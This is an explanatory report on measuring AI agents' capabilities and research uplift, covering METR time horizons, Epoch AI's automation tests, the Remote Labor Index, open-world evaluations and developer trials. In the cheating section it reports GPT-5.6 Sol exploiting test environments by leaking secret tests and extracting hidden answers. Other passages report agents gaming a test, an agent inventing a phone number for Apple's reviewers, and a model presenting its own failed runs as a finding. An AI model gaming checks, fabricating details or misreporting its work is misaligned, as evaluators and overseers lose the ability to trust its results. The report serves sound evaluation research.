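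An agent's success rate can vary widely across tasks that take people about the same time. METR reports that GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much METR's time horizons depend on its measurements of how long tasks take humans. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the time it takes the best models' horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If everyone METR timed had been twice as slow, all the horizons would double, but the growth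 from one model to the next would stay the same. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Long tasks would then look too short, and METR would be underestimating the growth.

A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

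### Messier tasks

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested whether agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. They listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or real-time coordination, and counted how many applied to each task, excluding tasks that take people only seconds.

Each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after controlling for task length. But agents improved equally fast on tidier and messier tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, with no sign of a plateau.

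This is only weak evidence about research. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 factors and none had more than eight, whereas Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Every task was also scored by a program, so even the messiest ones had a clear measure of success.

In their comparison of failed runs, 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two of 32 for o1, a later model. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, either by submitting nonsense or by not checking its answer. Agents get an error message when a command fails, but often get no signal when their answer is wrong or incomplete. o1 had learned to use error messages, but still did badly without that feedback. However, its failures were on harder tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

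### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its time-horizon plot on November 20, 2026, with the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

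On checkable tasks, the exponential trend continues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The 2025 study found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold growth a year. Its estimate from 2024 models alone was about three months, but there were too few of those models to extrapolate from.

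Timing people on the longer tasks is expensive. METR's previous suite, released in January, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian say that METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at each of 31 week-long tasks would take almost 5,000 hours, about twice as long as all the human attempts in the 2025 study combined. Cost is probably one reason most human times in the new suite are estimates.

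Experts' estimates of task times are a bigger problem for the trend than slow workers are. If experts overestimate the times for only the longest tasks, the newest models' horizons rise while the older models' stay the same, which makes progress look faster than it is. In the previous suite, 29% of the tasks used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

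METR also gave models tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own work. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR would need to use a design.

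Feedback on this task is slow because a useful evaluation has to measure something that existing ones miss, and its designer may not find out whether it does until several models have taken it. The agent has to anticipate such problems, whereas a programmer can find them by running the code. The graders' standard was also demanding because METR's staff know which evaluations they already have and what they plan to do next. A capable new employee might also propose several evaluations that METR has no use for.

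In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA) or something like it. It had already used LMCA in its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), which also included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a collection of this kind. It contains short texts that defend a position, for example in ethics, decision theory or AI safety, and 951 critiques of them that human experts have rated. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains how to score a model on LMCA. The model rates each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, and its error for a reasonably clear critique is

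error = 0.5 |Δoverall| + 0.2 |Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δclarity| + 0.1 |Δcorrectness| + 0.05 |Δdead weight| + 0.05 |Δsingle issue|

where Δ is the difference between the model's rating and that of a human reference rater. Centrality is how much the point under attack matters to the position, and strength is how well the attack succeeds. Dead weight is material that has nothing to do with the criticism, and the last scale measures whether the critique keeps to one issue.

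Suppose a critique attacks a central claim (centrality 0.9) with a confident but bad argument. The reference rater gives it 0.3 for strength, 0.6 for correctness and 0.3 overall. A model that wrongly accepts the argument gives 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and agrees with the rater on everything else. Its error is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (0.72 − 0.27) + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.32. A model that recognized the argument as bad could have an error close to zero.

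A program can compute this error, but the standard is still one person's opinion. A model that disagrees with the rater for a good reason gets a worse score, and people with training similar to the rater's may agree with the rater even when the rater is wrong. The models' worse scores are therefore evidence of worse judgment only to the extent that the reference ratings are right.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

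METR says that measurement is getting harder, partly because the human times are mostly estimates and there are too few judgment tasks to show how fast models are improving at them. Faisal quotes METR's Matt Putz as saying that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

Even on checkable tasks, the best models are beginning to fail too rarely for testers to estimate their time horizons precisely. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. The fitted curve then reaches 50%, the point that defines the horizon, at 256 hours, far beyond any task tested. A few more failed runs could lower the success rate on the 16-hour tasks to 70%, which would reduce the horizon to 91 hours.

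METR's estimates became this sensitive early in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less.

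Cheating can matter far more than either problem. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

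| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

In a hypothetical set of ten runs on long tasks, an agent succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the runs with cheating. Among the suite's longest tasks, a difference that large can move the measured time horizon by hundreds of hours.

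None of the three methods measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures probably makes the estimate too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes partly measures skill at getting past the grader. Discarding them may overstate a model's ability, because it may cheat most on the tasks it can't otherwise solve. Discarding Sol's cheating runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

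METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR also believes the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions could also change the measured horizon.

### A lag or a widening gap?

Agents may be worse at judgment by some factor but improving at it as fast as at other abilities. Suppose that their horizon on judgment tasks is an eighth of their horizon on checkable ones, and that both double every 3.6 months. Agents are then three doublings behind on judgment tasks, so they reach any given horizon on them about 11 months later. If the judgment horizon instead doubles only every seven months, the checkable horizon goes from 8 times as long to about 25 times as long within a year.

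The messiness results support a constant lag, though they are old and come from tasks that a program could score. METR also reports similar exponential trends in fields other than software, at different levels. The progress in designing evaluations shows at least that judgment is improving. On the dataset of conceptual arguments, models' scores closely track their general capabilities, so whatever makes models better overall also seems to improve their judgment of arguments.

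One reason the gap may be widening is that developers train models heavily on checkable problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is much harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* found that extra reasoning typically didn't improve the models' ratings. If the reasoning that models learn in training helps with proofs and programs but not with weighing arguments, more of the same training may do little to improve their judgment.

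Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is already growing. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. But part of the gap may come from errors in the extrapolations. Work inside a company also differs from METR's tasks in many ways besides judgment, including how much context it requires. Some of the assignments may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam addresses.

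There is good evidence that the gap exists now, but the evidence on whether it is growing is too weak to favor either view. METR (2026) distinguishes between the two kinds of work in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. It found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

To settle the question, testers would need to give the same judgment tasks to a series of models over a year or two. The graders should not know which model produced which answer, and they should regrade some old answers each time to show whether their standards have changed. They should also grade human answers as a baseline for usefulness. Detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 30% to 45% with the usual error rates takes about 160 independent answers from each model, and experts would have to read every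 one.

Only developers can test the explanation based on training, because only they have versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If that training greatly improves the model's coding but barely changes how experts grade its research plans, the gap will probably widen as developers do more of this training. If both improve, a constant lag is more likely.

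Measuring the effect of slow feedback requires a separate experiment. Agents and people would do identical tasks, with some in each group seeing their test results immediately and others only after several more decisions. If the delay reduced agents' success more than people's, that would show that the delay itself hurts agents' performance, even when the task has a clear right answer.

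## How can real assignments be turned into a test?

A tester can give an agent the same brief and files a worker would get, then have someone who knows the job decide whether to accept the result. Agents do much worse by this standard than their benchmark scores suggest. When the best agents tried Epoch AI's own work in October 2026, Epoch would have rejected or sent back everything they produced. On freelance projects, the best agent with a published result matches the professional about one time in six. But these tests are expensive and usually too small to compare agents precisely.

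### An employer's own tasks

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho described an attempt to have agents do three real work tasks. The agents had to rebuild a web interface for an economic model with 40 parameters, write an article in the organization's style, and move an article from Google Docs to two websites. They failed all three.

Epoch AI has since expanded this into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives results for six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Epoch AI, each model got about as much context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. A rubric listed what Epoch AI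 would require of an employee's work, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. But an output that meets most of its requirements may still be unusable until a person finds and fixes the failures. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%. The table gives the same calculation for better agents.

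| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An agent whose rubric score rose from 65% to 80% would still produce very little that the employer could use unchanged. A rise from 90% to 99% is smaller, but it would increase the share of usable outputs from one in three to nine in ten. Steady progress in the average score can therefore suddenly change how much work an employer hands over.

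Real requirements aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands an assignment tends to fail several at once. At the extreme, an agent could meet every requirement on 65% of its tasks and none on the others. Its average score would also be 65%, but its employer could use about two thirds of its work. Testers should therefore report the share of acceptable outputs as well as the average. With only 11 tasks, though, even if none of the outputs is acceptable, the true share could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

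Rubric items also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a simple one from the same assignment. The leading models did better on coding and data analysis.

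Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but the score no longer shows how much of the organization's work AI can do. If the chart task had been kept as a twelfth task, with equal weight and a perfect score, the average would have been 68%, and the leading model would have had one acceptable output. An employer who wants to track automation over the years should keep solved tasks in the total.

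*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers a newer round with six models, including the two in the title. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Work that somebody paid for

An employer who writes the tasks and the rubric and also judges the results has a lot of discretion. The Remote Labor Index reduces that discretion by using projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less, and that the median price was $200. GDPval's tasks, by comparison, take professionals about seven hours.

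An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and would be "accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. This is a stricter standard than whether a real client would buy the work, because a real client has no professional version to compare it with and might settle for something worse. However, a real client can ask for changes.

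One client, for example, wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The agent had to deliver a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes Claude Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier models' attempts, but still unprofessional because its prongs were crudely rounded. A rubric might have given the ring most of the points despite that flaw.

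When the index came out in 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026 Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects, the margin of error would be about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

The setup improved along with the models, so the models account for only part of the rise. The first agents could spend $30 per project. In July, the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor if the project needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety could measure how much of the rise came from the models by running an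 older one in the new setup, such as Opus 4.6, which had scored 4.2% in a different scaffold.

In the same update, the Center for AI Safety tested a cheaper grader, an agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center set the grader's strictness to match human judges on four earlier models. On the next two models, the grader accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, between two and three times as much as human judges did. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

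GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom redesign shows what an AI judge can miss. GPT-5.5's realistic picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge would have to open the model in the right program to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating such programs. Evaluators therefore need to recheck an AI judge on new agents, even if it was accurate on last year's.

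Success rates on the index also didn't fall as projects got longer, although METR's time horizon method depends on such a decline. Current agents can't do some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some programming that would take a person hours. The best agent succeeded on only about 38 of the 240 projects, so a modest decline would be hard to detect. Still, a time horizon measured on software probably shouldn't be applied to freelance work in general.

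The index is a better model for judging open-ended work than for assigning it. In each project, a client has already decided what to make. The index also excludes projects that involve direct contact with clients or take a long time to evaluate, and research often has both features.

### Open-world evaluations

For longer and less predictable work, a tester may be able to run only one or two cases. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defines a kind of test for this situation, using the five criteria in the table. A test doesn't have to meet all five, so the paper includes Anthropic's experiment in which Claude wrote a C compiler for about $20,000, although the agents worked in a closed environment.

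| Criterion | Open-world evaluation | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A real one, such as a live online service | A closed test environment |
| Time the work would take a person | Days or weeks | Minutes or hours |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | A large collection |
| Human help | People can step in when the agent gets stuck | People only set up the test and fix faults in it |
| Evaluation | Mainly close reading of the logs | Mainly an average score |

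They allow help to find out what agents can do at their best. An agent might get stuck at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block software, even if it could do everything else in the project. A benchmark would record a failure. If a person solves the CAPTCHA, the tester can see whether the agent can do the rest.

In Kapoor and colleagues' first case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent ran in OpenClaw, the scaffold they later used for their shadow evaluations. They chose a simple app because they were more interested in the steps after the programming. The agent had to prepare the store listing, put a privacy policy online, fill out Apple's forms and pass its review.

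The agent wrote an app for breathing exercises and submitted it in 45 minutes, at a cost of about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it. Meanwhile the agent checked for news every five minutes, which brought the total to about $1,000. Checking cost $35 an hour at first, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days, but without being told to, the agent cut this to $3 an hour by using sub-agents and shorter memory files.

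The agent made two errors while publishing the app. It couldn't find login details that the team had already given it, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, and Apple approved the app anyway. People stepped in four other times, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute those interventions to Apple's rules or to faults in their setup. The app works well apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

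One success can't establish how reliable the agent is, but even an agent that succeeds only one time in 20 would be useful to a spammer. At $25 per attempt, excluding monitoring costs, it would publish one app per $500 spent. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warned Apple four weeks before they published the result.

The argument doesn't carry over easily to research, which has no equivalent of Apple's review to identify the successes without extra work. A research group that wants to delegate a project therefore needs to know the success rate.

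### A procedure for less structured work

The tester should begin by writing down what success would show. In January 2026, hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents spent a week building a web browser with more than a million lines of code. The project was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for days on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can make a browser people would want to use. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about it partly because its makers hadn't specified which of these abilities they were testing.

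The tester also has to decide in advance what help people may give. In a research project, restarting a crashed machine or approving a login could carry no penalty, while answering a question that the brief already answers could count against the agent. Suggesting a hypothesis should not be allowed, unless the aim is to study people and agents working together. The tester should log the exact wording of every intervention, because a few words can change the result. In one experiment, Claude Code and Codex tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed on their own and gamed the test, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. If the guidance had been left out of the report, readers would have credited the agent with a person's ideas.

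Before the run, people who disagree about AI should record how likely they think success is and how they expect the agent to fail, because almost any outcome of a single run can seem obvious in hindsight. Predictions about particular events, like those the shadow-evaluation team collected, are especially useful because one run can test many of them. Broader forecasts are useful only if the tester keeps the task. For example, someone will have to rerun the three Epoch AI assignments to check Ho's prediction that AI would no longer fail them by the end of the decade.

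Pilot runs can reveal faults in the scaffold before they spoil the result. Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight hours of staff time and $50 setting up their agent, then did two dry runs, which uncovered many problems. But those runs stopped before Apple's review, so they couldn't show how much the agent would spend waiting for it. A pilot should cover every stage of the work, preferably on a different assignment of the same kind. After that, the tester should not change the scaffold, because each repair may add some of the tester's knowledge of the real task.

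Someone must read the logs, because the finished work may not show how the agent produced it. Kapoor and colleagues discovered an invented phone number only in a later round of review, after Apple had received it. They now plan to monitor agents during the run as well. The logs of a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, so readers will need AI to search them and will still miss things. Publishing the logs lets others look for what the first readers missed.

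People should also do the assignment, with the same brief, deadline and tools as the agent. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the agent failed because it lacks judgment or because the brief was bad. The judges shouldn't know which results came from people. Experienced employees would know things that aren't in the brief, so they are the right comparison only if the tester is deciding whether to give the work to them or to the agent.

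At least two judges should grade every result, and the tester should correct their rate of agreement for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is how often the judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree if each handed out the same share of acceptances at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting agreement for chance matters most when nearly every project fails. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators on the Remote Labor Index. Two judges who each accept a random 2.5% of projects will agree on about 95.1% of them, because both reject almost everything. For an agent with a 2.5% automation rate, 94.4% agreement would be slightly worse than chance. At a rate of 15.8%, chance agreement falls to about 73%, and the same 94.4% gives a respectable kappa of 0.79.

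### A study with two levels of each choice

A tester who changes the brief, the scaffold and the grader together can't tell which of them changed the score. A small study could separate their effects by testing two versions of each in every combination.

The short brief would state only the research question, and the long one would add the conditions an acceptable answer must meet. One scaffold would be a plain loop, and the other would add a critic that sends work back, like the one in the Remote Labor Index. One grader would be an AI model that reads only the final report. The other would be a pair of experts who can also open the code and data.

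With eight assignments from unpublished projects and two runs of each combination of brief and scaffold, the study needs 64 runs of one model. Both graders judge the same reports, so the second requires no extra runs. At $150 per run, the agents would cost $9,600. If each expert spends three hours on a report, the experts' work would take 384 hours and probably cost more than the agents.

The graders must apply the same standard to reports from both briefs and not know which brief the agent had. If they graded the long-brief reports against the listed conditions and the others by general impression, the study would be changing the grading method as well as the brief.

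The table shows invented results, as the share of reports that each grader accepts.

| Brief and scaffold | AI model reading the report | Experts with code and data |
|---|---|---|
| Short brief, plain loop | 40% | 10% |
| Short brief, critic | 60% | 15% |
| Long brief, plain loop | 55% | 30% |
| Long brief, critic | 75% | 50% |

The critic adds 20 points to the AI grader's scores with either brief. It adds 20 points to the experts' scores with the long brief but only 5 with the short one. A tester who used only the AI grader would have missed this difference between the briefs. One possible explanation is that the critic can check a report against stated conditions but can't work out what a good answer needs. With the short brief, it would then mostly improve how reports score with another AI model.

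Each run counts in two comparisons, because the 64 runs divide equally by brief length and also by scaffold. With 32 runs on each side, the margin of error on the experts' verdicts would be roughly 20 points either way. That is small enough to detect the average gain the experts found from the long brief, 27.5 points, but not the 12.5 points they found from the critic. Confirming that the critic helps 15 points more with the long brief than with the short one would take more than 900 runs. The small version can detect a large effect and help researchers decide what to look for in the logs, but it can't establish how the three choices interact.

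People should also do the eight assignments, half of them with each brief. If the short brief lowers their acceptance rate as much as it lowers the agents', the missing information is probably the cause. If people do nearly as well without the conditions, the agents are worse than people at working out what the assignment requires.

### What it costs to use real work

Each judgment of real work takes a skilled person's time. The Remote Labor Index needs 720 verdicts for each new agent, three per project, which makes it hard to test new agents often. Open-world evaluations need fewer judgments because they have very few cases, but with so few, luck can easily outweigh the difference between two models. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations are no use for ranking agents.

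The evaluator's discretion is harder to quantify. Epoch AI decided which of its tasks to include, what its employees' standard was and when to retire a task. Kapoor and colleagues decided that only one of their five interventions counted against the agent. Both explained their choices, and those of Kapoor and colleagues look reasonable, but a less sympathetic evaluator could say that the agent needed human help five times in the same run. Writing the rules before the run reduces this discretion.

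Real settings also change. Apple may review apps differently next year, and an agent with internet access may find a solution that wasn't there before. Publishing the logs makes this worse, because a later agent can read them or a developer can train on them. The Remote Labor Index limits the problem by publishing ten projects and keeping 230 private. A tester with only one assignment will have to choose between letting others check the result and using the task again.

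## Do test results predict how much AI speeds up research?

Agents that score higher on tests generally help people more, but the scores don't predict by how much. A test measures what an agent does alone. Uplift, the gain in speed or quality that people get from using AI, also depends on how long they spend checking its work and how much of their job it can't do. Estimates of uplift range from a slowdown among software developers in early 2025 to a doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic in October 2026.

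### Slower with AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, which go quickly anyway. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

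Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward still believed it had saved 20%. Self-reported gains are therefore weak evidence of actual speedup, even when they come from experts.

The trial also contained little open-ended work. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant explains that they left out large, loosely defined projects, where AI might have helped more, because these were hard to turn into tasks for the study. The participant also held back daunting tasks because METR might have assigned them to the group without AI.

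### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR (2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. METR nevertheless thinks that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 and that the true gain was probably larger than the measured one.

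The problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

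One participant admitted avoiding issues that would take a person 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has one such issue and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and about 18 with AI, so AI more than doubles the developer's speed. If the developer leaves the 20-hour issue out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimates how much this selection could matter. The measured speedup is about 6% overall, and it rises to 20% when the missing tasks and developers are filled in using deliberately generous assumptions. Selection could therefore hide a large part of the gain, but even the generous estimate is modest.

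METR has considered paying more, running shorter experiments, and assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none. Under the last plan, developers couldn't hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Another option is to give everyone the same task.

### Two models on one task

In a pilot reported on November 30, 2026, in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time for a fixed task, which was to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

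Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, which avoids the worst problem of the earlier trial. But the 1.8 figure compares a newer model with an older one, so the pilot doesn't measure the gain over working without AI, which is probably larger.

A speedup of this kind also doesn't show how much better the results were. If each doubling of working time cuts two minutes from the script's running time, whichever model people use, a 1.8-times speedup means that after eight hours of work, the Fable 5 group's script finishes less than two minutes sooner. If each doubling cuts 20 minutes, the same speedup means it finishes about 17 minutes sooner.

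The pilot may overstate the gain in ordinary research because the participants knew from the start which number to improve. Agents do especially well on such tasks, and Fable 5 had led in similar speedruns. A researcher would normally have to decide whether the script was worth speeding up. Participants new to the script may also have gained more than its regular users would, since AI can make up for some missing knowledge of the code. Active time also excludes any hours the person spent waiting for the agent, and such waits could delay a real project.

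METR's experiment may also understate the gain from AI. Outside an experiment, researchers can give a new model the work it does best, use the waiting time for something else, or start projects that were too much trouble before. A fixed task rules out most of these benefits. METR could learn which effect is larger by repeating the experiment with several tasks, including some where the participants have to choose the goal.

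### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) draws on internal records to examine how the company's researchers use coding agents for tasks they choose themselves. The table gives the share of these delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

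| Time a person would need (estimated) | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Code is usually easier to check than a judgment about whether a training run looks healthy, so a checkable result didn't guarantee success. Serving code may require more knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

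According to OpenAI's September report in the same series, an AI classifier judged success up to July by reviewing the sessions for evidence of the outcome, and OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. If the October figures also exclude such sessions, they could be far from the true success rate. Suppose that 40 of 100 sessions have no clear outcome and agents succeed in 46% of the other 60, or about 28. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Open-ended tasks probably have uncertain outcomes more often than others, so the figures would be least informative about them.

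Researchers also tend to delegate harder work as agents improve, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement.

### When is a 46% success rate useful?

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person spends c hours on instructions and checking. If a failed attempt is worthless and the person then does the task by hand, the expected time is

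c + (1 − p) × T

Delegating saves time only if c is less than p × T. The table shows this limit for two hypothetical tasks, using the success rates in OpenAI's figures.

| Chance that the agent succeeds | Limit if the person needs 3 hours | Limit if the person needs 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 46% | 83 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 79% | 142 minutes | 24 minutes |

An expert who knows the code may need only 30 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer three hours. To save time with an agent, the expert must instruct it and check its work within 14 minutes, while the newcomer has 83. This may help explain why developers in METR's early 2025 trial were slower with AI on projects they had worked on for years, though the trial didn't test this explanation. Automatic tests shorten the checking only if people can trust them, and maintainers rejected much of the AI code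 that passed such tests.

The formula overstates the time lost to failures, because a researcher can often correct an agent and let it continue. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may still save the researcher most of that afternoon, but its work doesn't count toward the 46%.

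The formula also leaves out the cost of the agent. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest bills at $23,000 a day in November. Across the research organization, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day a person worked. This doesn't show that research went four times as fast, since some of the agents' work failed and some wouldn't have been worth a person's time.

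### Twice the pace at Anthropic

To find out whether all this activity speeds up research as a whole, METR examined Anthropic's progress directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes its findings. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

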